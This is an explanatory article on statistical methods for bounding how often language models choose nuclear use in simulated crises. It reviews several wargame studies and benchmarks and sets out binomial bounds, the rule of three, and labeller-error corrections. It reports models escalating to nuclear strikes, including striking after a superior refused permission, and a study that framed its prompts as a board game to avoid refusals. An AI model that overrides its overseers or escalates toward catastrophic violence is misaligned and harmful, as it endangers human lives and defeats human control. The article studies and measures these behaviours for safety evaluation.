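# Bounding the rate of nuclear choices by language models when simulations show none or few

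## Simulated nuclear crises and the counts they report

In a simulated nuclear crisis, a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) receives a written account of a confrontation between states and picks the next move for one of them. The possible moves usually range from diplomacy through war to the use of nuclear weapons. Researchers repeat the exercise many times and count how often the model chooses to use nuclear weapons.

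These simulations developed from wargames, in which people play out a conflict under set rules. Scholars of international relations use wargames to study events that have happened too rarely to be studied from history alone, and replacing human players with language models makes a game easy to repeat. The games also test the models. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites a news report that the US Department of Defense was trying out five language models for military planning in July 2023. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep humans in control of nuclear use, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), but a model can still shape the assessments and options those humans receive.

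Some models have never chosen to use nuclear weapons in a simulated crisis, and others have done so a few times in thousands of answers. A count of zero does not prove that the underlying rate is zero, so statistical methods are needed to estimate how low it must be.

### Long games and single questions

In the simulation by Rivera and colleagues, one language model plays eight fictional nations, each named after a colour and given goals and a history loosely based on those of a real country. A game lasts 14 turns, and each turn stands for a day. Every day, the program sends each nation a prompt describing the state of the world and recent events. The model writes up to 250 words of private reasoning, then chooses at most three actions, not counting messages, from a menu of 27. These range from trade agreements to a full nuclear attack, which only a nation with nuclear capability can carry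 out. A second model, GPT-3.5, summarises the consequences, and the program adds the summary to the next day's prompts. Rivera and colleagues did not tell the models that this was a simulation. They ran ten games per model from each of three starting situations (a neutral one, one after an invasion and one after a cyberattack).

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set three models against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Both sides move at the same time. Each turn, a model assesses the situation, forecasts the opponent's move, announces an intention and then picks an action, which need not match the announcement. The actions form a ladder of 30 rungs from complete surrender to full strategic nuclear war. The models see only verbal descriptions of the rungs, but Payne gives each rung a numerical score, with 450 for the first tactical nuclear use and 1,000 for full strategic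 nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program has a small probability of replacing the chosen action with a more escalatory one.

In the tests of Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Deployed!*, a single model faces up to 30 rounds of mostly bad news. A second model narrates the events, with a 75% chance that the last action turned out badly. Exactly one available action is catastrophic, and in the two war scenarios it is a nuclear strike. The model may ask a superior for permission to strike, and the superior always refuses. The run ends when the model strikes anyway or the rounds are used up. (Two further scenarios take place in a biology laboratory and involve no nuclear weapons.)

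League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, replaced the menu with free-text moves. Their game has two nuclear-armed nations, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own agendas. In the second, Red also had new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third, they gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms.

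*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) scripts nine rounds of a crisis and asks the model only for the tenth and last move, on a scale from 0 (pass) to 10 (nuclear launch). The model advises a country called Alpha, which alone has nuclear weapons, so a launch wins at once and carries no risk of retaliation. Touchent presented the crisis as an academic board game because several models refuse direct questions about a nuclear strike. Alpha's need for the weapon varies across three scenarios, in which it is losing, level or already winning. Touchent tested nine models on each scenario in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

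NDM Bench, the benchmark of Jensen and colleagues, is much larger. Two specialists in international relations wrote 76 scenarios about escalation and 75 about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The program fills in the nuclear-armed state that the model is advising and the adversary, if there is one. Each prompt comes in three versions, one plain and two with added sentences that describe an existential threat and mention a nuclear strike as an option. That makes 5,916 escalation prompts. The model must choose among no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use.

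A *run* is one complete play of a game or one answer to a single question. A *scenario* is the written crisis that one or more prompts are based on. A *nuclear choice* is an output that counts as choosing or recommending nuclear use under a rule the researchers fixed before counting. They count threats separately.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The software adds that token to the text, and the model uses the extended text to compute the next set of probabilities. A different random draw in the first sentence of the reasoning can therefore lead to a different action at the end.

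Two settings, temperature and top-p, control the draw. Temperature rescales the probabilities. A value of 1 leaves them unchanged, lower values shift probability towards the likelier tokens, and near 0 the software takes the likeliest token almost every time. Top-p excludes the least likely tokens. At 0.9, the software keeps only the likeliest tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. Jensen and colleagues used a temperature of 1. Rivera and colleagues also used 1 for most models, with a top-p of 0.9, and Xu and colleagues set both to 0.9.

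Top-p sampling can keep rare choices out of the counts because it excludes the least likely tokens. Suppose that when a model decides, the token for a nuclear strike has a probability of 1%, and safer tokens fill the first 90%. With a top-p of 0.9, the software can never draw the strike at that point, although a different line of reasoning might make the strike likely enough to be included. A rate of nuclear choices therefore applies to a model together with its sampling settings, and a count of zero with a top-p of 0.9 is somewhat weaker evidence about the same model without that cutoff.

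A model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. In Touchent's data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 12 of 30 runs of one unchanged English prompt, in the scenario where Alpha is already winning. Jensen and colleagues put each of their prompts to every model five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of them, the same model chose a nuclear option (threat or use) in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some of that variation may come from the order of the options, which Jensen and colleagues reshuffled for every run, but the effect of order looks modest. Across the eight models, each of the five positions attracted between 17% and 23% of the answers, compared with the 20% expected if order had no effect. *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), Scale AI's announcement of the benchmark it built with the Center for Strategic and International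 Studies, recommends several runs per prompt because answers vary.

### From an observed share to a true rate

The simplest model of such a test has two assumptions. Every run has the same probability *p* of ending in a nuclear choice, and the result of one run has no bearing on the result of another. This *p* is the true rate. Nobody observes it directly. What the researcher gets is a count, X, out of *n* runs, and under the two assumptions the count follows the binomial distribution:

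P(X = k) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which *k* of the *n* runs contain the nuclear choice. The average count over many tests is *np*. The observed share, X/n, varies around *p* with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n).

If a model's true rate is 1%, the formula gives a chance of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, that 100 runs will include no nuclear choice. The chance of exactly one is also about 37%, of two 18%, and of three or more 8%. Four teams that each ran this model 100 times could therefore accurately report shares of 0%, 0%, 1% and 2%, and a reader might conclude that they had tested different models or that somebody had made a mistake.

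In a benchmark of many prompts, the rate differs from prompt to prompt, so *p* is an average over that particular set, weighted as the researchers chose. The overall share estimates this average. Answers to the same scenario also tend to resemble each other, which violates the assumption of independence and requires a correction.

Statisticians use the count to calculate an interval for the true rate or, where only the worst case matters, an upper bound. The confidence level describes how the method performs over many uses. If researchers repeated the whole test many times and computed a 95% upper bound each time, the bound should lie at or above the true rate in at least 95% of the repetitions. This does not mean that, after one particular test, there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies below the bound. Calculating that probability requires a prior, which is a distribution for the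 true rate before the runs.

Coverage is how often the rule produces an interval that contains the true rate, and it can fall well short of the advertised level, especially when events are rare. Rivera and colleagues, for example, report nuclear actions by GPT-4 and Claude-2.0 as 0.00% of all actions, with a 95% margin of plus or minus 0.00%. A margin based on the spread between runs will always be zero in such cases, because ten runs without a nuclear action have no spread. If the same kind of margin is used for the model with a true rate of 1%, 37% of tests of 100 runs will have a count of zero and an interval that contains only zero. Those intervals miss the true rate, so the coverage of this nominal 95% interval is at most 63%.

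### The counts

The table lists nuclear use in the six studies and leaves out nuclear threats. The third version of League and Dawson's game has no count.

| Study | One run | Runs per model | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | A 14-turn game, with one model as all eight nations | 30 (10 in each of 3 scenarios) | GPT-4 and Claude-2.0: none. Llama-2-Chat: 11 actions. GPT-3.5: 29 actions. GPT-4-Base: 594 actions |
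| Xu and colleagues | Up to 30 rounds with one model | 200 (100 in each of 2 war scenarios) | Claude-3.5-Sonnet: none. Most of the 12 models: 13% to 99% of runs, a range that includes the laboratory scenarios |
| Payne | One side of a two-player game | 14 | Full strategic war: Claude Sonnet 4 in 0, Gemini 3 Flash in 1, GPT-5.2 in 2. Tactical use or beyond: 12, 11 and 9 |
| Touchent | One answer | 360 (30 in each of 12 combinations of scenario and language) | From 0% to 100%, depending on model, scenario and language |
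| Jensen and colleagues | One answer | 29,580 (5,916 prompts, 5 times each) | Claude Sonnet 4.5: none. GPT-5.2: under 0.01%. Six others: 0.65% to 1.93% |
| League and Dawson | One game | A few in each of 3 versions | None in the first two versions; nuclear use in the third |

For the entries from Rivera and colleagues, the table multiplies the reported average number of nuclear actions per game by ten games and adds up the three scenarios. One game can contain several nuclear actions, so GPT-3.5's 29 actions may have occurred in fewer than 29 of its 30 games. A count of zero, however, means that none of the 30 games included a nuclear action. GPT-4-Base, which has by far the highest count, is a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. Rivera and colleagues do not consider it representative of models in use.

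Payne reports full strategic war in 0%, 7% and 14% of games, in a tournament of 21 games and 329 turns. These percentages fit a count of seats rather than games, since 7% of 21 is not a whole number. Each model played six games against each of its two rivals and one against a copy of itself, in which it held both sides, so it had 6 + 6 + 2 = 14 seats. The headline percentages therefore correspond to zero, one and two seats out of 14. Payne's other percentages also match whole numbers of seats: 86% is 12, 79% is 11 and 64% is 9. Both of GPT-5.2's cases came from the accident mechanism, after the model had chosen a lower rung, which leaves one deliberate choice of full strategic war in the whole tournament.

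Counts this small are very weak evidence of which model is the most restrained. If all three models had the same true rate of one in 14, each would still have a 35% chance of no cases in 14 seats and a 19% chance of exactly two.

In Touchent's results, 14 of the 108 combinations of model, scenario and language show no launches. All 14 are from Claude models, and each is based on 30 runs. Some of the rates printed for Gemini 3 Flash, such as 79% and 88%, cannot come from exactly 30 answers, so some runs presumably gave no usable answer. This does not affect the 14 combinations with no launches.

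Of the simulations that report no nuclear use, NDM Bench has by far the most answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a valid answer to all 29,580 escalation questions, with no refusals, and never chose nuclear use, though it chose a nuclear threat in about 10% of cases. The figure for GPT-5.2 is harder to turn into a count because Jensen and colleagues compute the share within each scenario and then average over the 76 scenarios, giving each equal weight however many prompts it has. If all scenarios had the same number of prompts, a share above zero but under 0.01% would mean one or two answers. With unequal numbers it could be a few more. The weighting doesn't affect Claude's result, because its share is zero in every scenario.

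Xu and colleagues write that Claude-3.5-Sonnet "consistently refuses to act in War", but give no figure. The table's entry of no strikes in 200 runs across the two war scenarios is an interpretation of that statement. League and Dawson's game versions with no nuclear use are the weakest evidence, because even over five runs, a model that used nuclear weapons in a fifth of its games would use none about a third of the time. League and Dawson acknowledge that a few runs per version cannot show whether escalation comes from the models or from the objectives the game gives them.

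The rates range from zero to 100% and depend as much on the setup as on the model. GPT-5.2, which appears in three of the studies, chose nuclear use in under 0.01% of its answers on NDM Bench, went at least as far as tactical use in 9 of 14 seats in Payne's tournament, and launched in 93% to 100% of runs in every scenario and language that Touchent tried. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English when Alpha was level or winning, but launched in 90% of runs when Alpha was losing. A rate of 93% is clearly high whichever method is used to compute the interval. The choice of method begins to matter when the count is zero or close to it, as for GPT-4 and Claude-2.0 in 2024 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 on NDM Bench.

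Most of these counts describe models that newer ones have replaced. GPT-4, Claude-2.0 and the others from 2024 are now of historical interest, as is the GPT-4o and Claude-3.5-Sonnet generation that Xu and colleagues tested. The models in the 2026 studies also have successors. By December 2026, OpenAI had moved from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, Google from Gemini 3 and 3.1 to Gemini 4, and DeepSeek from V3.2 to V4.1. Anthropic had replaced Sonnet 4, 4.5 and 4.6 with Sonnet 5.5, and the Opus and Haiku versions that Touchent used with Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. But an older model can stay in service for some time after its successor appears. Jensen and colleagues still accessed GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 through ordinary commercial services between July and October 2026.

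## Deciding what is counted

In Payne's tournament, Claude Sonnet 4 crossed the nuclear line in 0, 9, 12 or all 14 of its seats (a seat is one side of one game), depending on where the line is drawn. No statistical method can correct for a line drawn after seeing the results, so the rule has to be written before the first run. It must specify which event counts, the denominator of the rate, how to treat refusals and unusable answers, and how far to trust the person or system that labels the outputs.

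### The event

Payne sets four thresholds on the escalation ladder. The table converts the reported percentages into seats out of 14 and adds a row for deliberate choices.

| Event | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher (125+) | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| "Tactical use" or higher (450+) | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Strategic threat or higher (850+) | 9 | 4 | 5 |
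| Full strategic war (1,000) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Full strategic war, chosen deliberately | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Judged by the 450 line, Claude is the most dangerous of the three models. Judged by full strategic war, it is the safest.

The 450 line also misclassifies some actions. Two of the rungs above it are threats: at 850 a state targets major cities and demands surrender, and at 950 it prepares a strategic strike and offers a last chance. A model that jumps from conventional fighting straight to 850 is counted in the "tactical use" row, although it has used no nuclear weapon. This could happen, since Payne mentions three strategic threats that came before any nuclear use. A nuclear demonstration (an atmospheric test or remote detonation, at 250) falls below the line, although a weapon explodes. A list of named actions avoids both problems. Rivera and colleagues used such a list, which counts a tactical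 nuclear strike and a full nuclear attack as nuclear, and acquiring nuclear weapons as non-violent escalation.

Counting nuclear threats and nuclear use separately, with a bound for each, is more informative than combining them. Jensen and colleagues offered the two as separate options but merged them in their headline rate. ERNIE 4.5 has the lowest merged rate of the eight models, at 8.3%, compared with 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For nuclear use alone, however, Claude's rate is zero and ERNIE's is 0.65%. There is also no neutral way to rank the severity of a threat. The Militarized Interstate Dispute data, a standard record of conflicts between states, place a nuclear alert below a conventional attack, whereas NDM Bench puts nuclear threats in its top tier.

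Recommending a strike also differs from ordering one. In the NDM Bench prompt, the model is an advisor that recommends an action, while the models in Rivera and colleagues' games act directly for their nations. In Xu and colleagues' simulation, the model takes an intermediate step when it asks a superior for permission to strike. A test should count recommendations if it evaluates an advisory tool and actions if it evaluates an autonomous agent.

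The last complication is that simulated accidents can make an outcome more severe than the action the model chose. In Payne's game, any action at 125 or above has a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of an accident, depending on how high the model rates the risk of miscalculation, and an accident moves the action up by one to three rungs. GPT-5.2 reached full strategic war by accident twice, after choosing an expanded nuclear campaign (725) in one case and a final nuclear warning (950) in the other. Even so, some of Payne's own footnotes record GPT-5.2 as having chosen strategic war.

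The same mechanism can produce nuclear use by a model that only threatens it. The rung above a nuclear threat (350) is limited nuclear use (450), so a model that makes such a threat on ten turns, with a 10% accident risk each time, has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% chance of at least one accidental use. Counting outcomes would probably attribute nuclear use to this model even though it never chose it. To measure the model's choices, the log should record the chosen action and the resulting action separately, and the count should use the chosen one. Outcomes matter if the question is about the whole system, including accidents.

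### The unit

Payne reports that 95% of games saw tactical nuclear use and that each model crossed that threshold in 64% to 86% of its games. The figures differ because the first counts games in which at least one side crossed the threshold (20 of 21), while the second counts each side separately (32 of 42, or 76% overall). These counts imply that both sides crossed it in 12 games, one side in eight, and neither in one.

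Counting single decisions gives a far lower rate. The 329 turns contain about 658 decisions, two per turn. Payne lists 28 turns on which a model chose 450 or higher and the game then continued. At most 42 more such choices could have come on the last turn of a game, so between 4% and 11% of decisions were at or above 450. The rate for the same tournament is therefore 95%, 76% or less than 11%, depending on what is counted.

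If every turn has the same probability *p* of a nuclear choice, and turns are independent, the probability of at least one in a game of *T* turns is

P(game) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

If the rate is 0.1% per turn and turns are independent, 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or 3.9%, of 40-turn games will include at least one nuclear choice. Multiplying 40 by 0.1% gives 0.04, the average number of nuclear choices per game. The share of games with at least one can't exceed this average, even if turns aren't independent, so multiplication gives an upper bound of 4% as long as the per-turn rate *p* is the true average over all the turns of the game.

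That condition is where things go wrong, because the rate can change sharply within a game. GPT-5.2 crossed the 450 line in one of its six seats without a deadline and in all eight with one, even though games without a deadline lasted about twice as long on average (21.6 turns against 11.1). In one game it showed what Payne describes as 18 turns of restraint and then chose multiple tactical strikes on turn 19. A per-turn rate from the first 18 turns would have predicted nothing of the kind. The formula still works if each turn gets its own probability, pₜ, of a first nuclear choice given that none has happened yet:

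P(game) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_T)

But nobody can estimate the later terms without playing the later turns. Counting whole games at their full length is simpler and assumes less.

The choice of unit also changes how large the test appears. In the neutral scenario of Rivera and colleagues, GPT-4 averaged 36.5 non-violent escalations per game, or 4.78% of its actions. A game therefore averaged about 760 actions, including messages, and the ten games had about 7,600, none of them nuclear. With no events in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound is roughly 3/*n*, which gives 0.04% per action. If each game is one trial, *n* is 10 and the exact bound is 26%.

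Counting actions instead of games multiplies *n* by 760 but adds no evidence about games. A bound of 0.04% per action, applied to a game of 760 actions, gives 26% per game again. The per-action bound is also too low if actions within a game resemble each other. Many of the 7,600 actions were never opportunities for a strike, since a message cannot be a nuclear attack and a nation without nuclear capability cannot order a full one. A per-action rate should leave those actions out of the denominator.

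NDM Bench has the same ambiguity at a larger scale. Its escalation part can be counted as 29,580 answers per model, 5,916 prompts or 76 scenarios. Jensen and colleagues treat the scenario as the unit of analysis because answers within the same scenario are correlated. As a rule, the unit should match the claim, so it is a crisis played to its end when the claim is about how often an agent would go nuclear in a crisis, and an answer when the claim is about one piece of advice.

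### Refusals and unusable answers

Jensen and colleagues distinguish a refusal, in which the model explicitly declines on safety or ethical grounds, from a failure, in which it neither gives a valid answer nor states a refusal. The model can fail by reaching the limit of 10,000 tokens before deciding or by picking an option that doesn't exist. Software extracted the answers, and people reviewed those it could not read, which made up fewer than 1%.

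GLM-4.7 had by far the most runs without a usable answer, with 4 refusals and 196 failures among its 29,580 escalation runs. Dropping all 200 leaves its rate of nuclear use at 0.98%. Counting them all as nuclear adds at most 0.68 percentage points, bringing the rate to about 1.65%. Neither extreme is likely to be right. A refusal can reasonably be counted as non-nuclear, because an advisor that declines to answer has not recommended a strike. Failures contain no answer and may not occur at random, since a model might run out of tokens more often on prompts where it has difficulty ruling out the nuclear option.

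For GLM, the choice between dropping unusable answers and counting them as nuclear changes the rate by less than a factor of two. For a model with no nuclear choices, the effect could be much larger. If a model had GLM's 200 unusable answers and no nuclear choices in the rest, dropping the 200 would give an upper bound of about 0.01%, while counting them as nuclear would give an observed rate of 0.68%, more than sixty times as high. GPT-5.2 had only one refusal, but even that could matter because its count of nuclear use may itself be as low as one.

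Asking again until the model gives a usable answer has the same effect as dropping the failures, and it also hides them. It is better to keep every run in the denominator, publish the number of refusals and failures, and give the worst-case rate next to the main one. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on NDM Bench, the two rates are the same because every answer was valid.

### Labelling errors

When a model picks from a menu, labelling is almost automatic, but errors are still possible. NDM Bench shuffles the options, so Jensen and colleagues had to translate each letter back into its meaning. One worked example in their appendix lists the conventional threat twice and omits the nuclear threat that Gemini apparently chose. Another swaps the texts for no intervention and high intervention. These slips may exist only in the printed examples, but a single one in the data could make a count of zero in 29,580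 wrong.

A person or a second language model has to label free-text moves, like those in League and Dawson's game, as nuclear or not. The labeller's sensitivity, *s*, is the share of real nuclear choices that it flags, and its false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of other outputs that it flags.

Suppose the labeller flags nothing in *n* runs. The data then limit the rate of *detected* nuclear choices, *s* · *p*, to about 3/n, and the bound on the true rate becomes

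p ≤ 3 / (s · n)

If the labeller flags no nuclear choices in 1,000 runs, the upper bound on their rate is 0.3% if it detects all of them, 0.6% if it detects half, and 1.5% if it detects a fifth. False alarms don't weaken these bounds, since they could only have raised the count.

Sensitivity can be much lower than expected. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared the automated quality check on a food-ordering assistant with a complete human review. The check flagged none of 100 conversations in which the reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the language model acting as judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the program that issued the final verdict never read the judge's scores and used only crashes and a few fixed rules. With *s* at zero, the bound above is infinite however many conversations are run. The obvious precaution when counting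 nuclear choices is to feed a known one through the entire pipeline and see whether the final count goes up.

Properly measuring the labeller's sensitivity, *s*, requires a set of outputs that people have labelled under the written rule. A restrained model makes few or no nuclear choices, so examples of them must come from other models, harsher prompts or human writers. The researcher mixes these examples, unmarked, into the labeller's ordinary work and counts how many it finds. If there are 60 examples and the labeller finds them all, *s* is at least 95%, with 95% confidence.

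*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a less perfect result. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of review comments were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs, a sensitivity of 87%, and wrongly flagged 3 of 94 others. With only 70 similar pairs, the sensitivity *s* could plausibly be as low as 79%, so a cautious bound uses 79%. The limits on *s* and on the count can each fail 5% of the time, so together they guarantee only 90% confidence. Setting each limit at 97.5% confidence restores the overall 95% and changes the 3 in the formula to 3.7.

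Examples borrowed from other models may not show how often the labeller errs on the model being studied. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that one calibration can serve several models only if the labeller errs equally on all of them. That is doubtful here, because models describe nuclear use differently. GPT-4-Base justified a nuclear attack in the simulation by Rivera and colleagues with the words "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-5.2 called its tactical strikes in Payne's game a "controlled but decisive matching move". A labeller that catches every blunt case may miss some carefully worded ones, and one would expect careful wording from the models with the lowest counts.

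The sensitivity must use the same unit as the count. If a labeller detects 80% of nuclear actions and its misses are independent, it will detect over 99% of games that contain three such actions. Zhang and colleagues mix units in their table of recall (another word for sensitivity), which lists 0 of 100 conversations alongside 0 of 23 defects. The first figure is the share of all conversations that were flagged. A sensitivity would have the number of defective conversations as its denominator.

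False alarms become the main problem once the labeller does flag something. The observed rate is s·p + f·(1 − p), and solving for *p* gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for language-model labellers:

p = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

At a true rate of 0.1%, 10,000 runs would contain 10 nuclear choices. With the error rates of GPT-5.4 above, the labeller would flag about 9 of them, along with some 320 false alarms. The correction cannot fix such a count. If the observed rate falls below *f*, the estimate is negative, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes. An observed rate of 2% would give an estimate of −1.4%. For rare events, a person should read every flagged output and discard the false alarms, which is feasible with 330 texts. Reading a sample of the unflagged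 outputs is a weaker check than it seems, because even if a reader finds no nuclear choices in 300 of them, up to 1% of the unflagged outputs could still be nuclear choices.

### What to write down before the first run

- The actions that count as nuclear use, by name, with separate lists for threats, demonstrations and requests for permission.
- Whether the count covers recommendations or executed actions, and the model's choice or the outcome after accidents.
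- The unit of the rate, the length of a full game and the treatment of games that end early.
- The treatment of refusals, failures and repeated attempts, and the worst-case figure to publish beside the main one.
- Who or what labels the outputs, the lower limit on its sensitivity at the chosen unit, and who reads the flagged cases.
- Who settles borderline cases, without knowing which model wrote them.

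## Computing a bound from zero or a few nuclear choices

Claude Sonnet 4 reached full strategic war in none of its 14 seats in Payne's tournament, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose nuclear use in none of its 29,580 answers on NDM Bench. The observed share is 0% in both cases, but the second result is much stronger evidence of a low rate. Computing an upper bound for each rate quantifies the difference. The standard formulas treat runs as independent, so the real bound is higher when many runs share a scenario, as on NDM Bench.

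### The rule of three

If a model makes a nuclear choice with probability *p* in each run, it gets through one run without a nuclear choice with probability 1 − p, and through *n* independent runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls as *p* rises. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which it has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the *n*th root of both sides gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

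If a model never goes to full strategic war in 14 runs, the upper bound on its rate of doing so is 19.3%. At that rate, it would have a 5% chance of a zero count in 14 runs, and at any higher rate the chance would be smaller.

Logarithms turn the formula into one that needs no calculator. The first equation becomes n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is −ln 20, or about −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n · p is about 3 and

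p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. It slightly overstates the exact bound, so it errs on the side of caution. With ten runs it gives 30% instead of 25.9%, and with 200 runs the difference almost disappears.

The exact formula is the simplest case of a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented the shortcut to doctors in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, and Jovanovic and Levy re-examined it in 1997 in *A Look at the Rule of Three*. The same problem arises in drug trials. If none of 1,500 patients has a particular side effect, the drug may still cause it in up to one patient in 500.

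The 3 in the formula comes from the confidence level. A one-sided 99% bound is the rate at which the chance of a count of zero falls to 1%. Since ln 100 is about 4.6, that bound is 4.6/n. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Since ln 40 is about 3.7, its upper end for a count of zero is 3.7/n.

| Zero nuclear choices in | Runs | 95% bound | 3/n | Upper end of two-sided 95% interval | 99% bound |
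|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one scenario of Rivera and colleagues | 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 30.8% | 36.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, full strategic war in Payne's tournament | 14 | 19.3% | 21.4% | 23.2% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4, all three scenarios of Rivera and colleagues | 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 11.6% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Touchent's English prompts with Alpha level or winning | 60 | 4.9% | 5% | 6.0% | 7.4% |
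| A hypothetical third set of 30 runs added to the 60 | 90 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet, both war scenarios of Xu and colleagues | 200 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, NDM Bench | 29,580 | 0.010% | 0.010% | 0.012% | 0.016% |

When a row combines several scenarios, the bound applies to the average rate across them. The 4.9% bound for Claude Opus 4.6 did not hold in the scenario where Alpha is losing, in which the model launched in 90% of runs.

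The one-sided 95% bound, 3/n, is the right one when the only question is whether the rate lies below a target. The 3.7/n bound is for tables that give two-sided intervals for other models with counts above zero. Using 3/n for the zeros in such a table reduces coverage below 95%. Suppose a model's true rate is just over 3/n, so that it makes about three nuclear choices per test on average. It has a 5% chance of a count of zero, which gives a bound below the true rate, and a 1.2% chance of a count of eight or more, which gives an interval entirely above it. Coverage is then about 93.8%.

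The 99% bound suits tests in which wrongly passing a model would have serious consequences. A stricter level also helps when someone computes many bounds and then focuses on the lowest. Each of Touchent's 14 combinations with no launches in 30 runs has a 95% bound of 9.5%. But if the true rates of all 108 combinations were just above 9.5%, about five would show no launches by chance. To be 95% confident that all 108 bounds hold at once, one can divide the 5% chance of error by 108, which raises the bound for 0 of 30 to 22.6%. Dividing by 14 would not be enough, because those combinations were selected based on their results.

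### Why the usual margins of error fail

The margin of error in most opinion polls and many model evaluations comes from the standard error, which is the estimated standard deviation of the observed share. With *x* events in *n* runs and an observed share p̂ = x/n, the usual 95% interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The margin of error in a Wald interval is proportional to a square root that is zero when the count is zero. This produces results like the 0.00 ± 0.00% for GPT-4, whether the researcher ran the model ten times or ten thousand times.

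With a few events, the interval has a nonzero width but can include negative rates, which are impossible. The lower end is negative whenever the count is below n · 3.84/(n + 3.84). With 14 or more runs, this includes counts of one, two and three. A count of four or more always gives a lower end above zero.

Rivera and colleagues report that nuclear actions made up 0.20 ± 0.24% of Llama-2-Chat's actions in the neutral scenario, a range that starts at −0.04%. But Llama-2-Chat took four nuclear actions in those ten games, so its true rate must be above zero. The author checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) advises against printing symmetric error bars that lead to results such as negative error rates.

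Rivera and colleagues describe the error bars in their charts as bootstrapped. The bootstrap is a popular method that uses resampling instead of a formula. A program draws *n* results at random from the *n* observed ones, putting each back before the next draw, and calculates the share with a nuclear action. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the shares. If none of the original games has a nuclear action, none of the resampled games can have one either, so every share is zero. The bootstrap then gives a range from zero to zero, and so fails just as the Wald interval does.

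A bootstrap range of this kind can't extend below zero, because no resample has a negative share. The −0.04% for Llama-2-Chat probably comes from reporting a lopsided range as a single plus-or-minus margin.

### One or more nuclear choices

Clopper and Pearson's method works for any count. The upper limit is the rate at which a count of *x* or fewer would have a probability of only 2.5%, and the lower limit is the rate at which a count of *x* or more would. Nobody has to solve these equations by hand, because the answers are quantiles of the Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions between 0 and 1:

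lower limit = the 2.5% quantile of Beta(x, n − x + 1)

upper limit = the 97.5% quantile of Beta(x + 1, n − x)

For a one-sided 95% upper bound, 97.5% becomes 95% and the lower limit drops out. In a spreadsheet, the bound is BETA.INV(0.95, x + 1, n − x). With a count of zero, it equals 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the formula behind the rule of three. (The lower limit at zero is simply zero.)

The rule of three also has counterparts for higher counts. When the rate is low and the number of runs large, the upper limit is a fixed number divided by *n*:

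| Nuclear choices | One-sided 95% | Upper end of two-sided 95% | One-sided 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.7/n | 4.6/n |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 5.6/n | 6.6/n |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 7.2/n | 8.4/n |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 8.8/n | 10.0/n |
| 4 | 9.2/n | 10.2/n | 11.6/n |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 11.7/n | 13.1/n |

A single nuclear choice raises the 95% bound by more than half. If GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use once in its 29,580 answers on NDM Bench, its bound is 0.016%, and if it did so twice, 0.021%, compared with 0.010% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. (All three figures treat the answers as independent.)

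The Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927, is a repaired version of the Wald interval. The Wald interval calculates the standard error at the observed share, which is why it collapses at zero. Wilson's method instead goes through the possible true rates and calculates the standard error separately for each. A rate *p* belongs to the interval if the observed share lies within 1.96 of these standard errors:

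|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in *p*. With z = 1.96, its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± (z√n/(n + z²)) · √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n))

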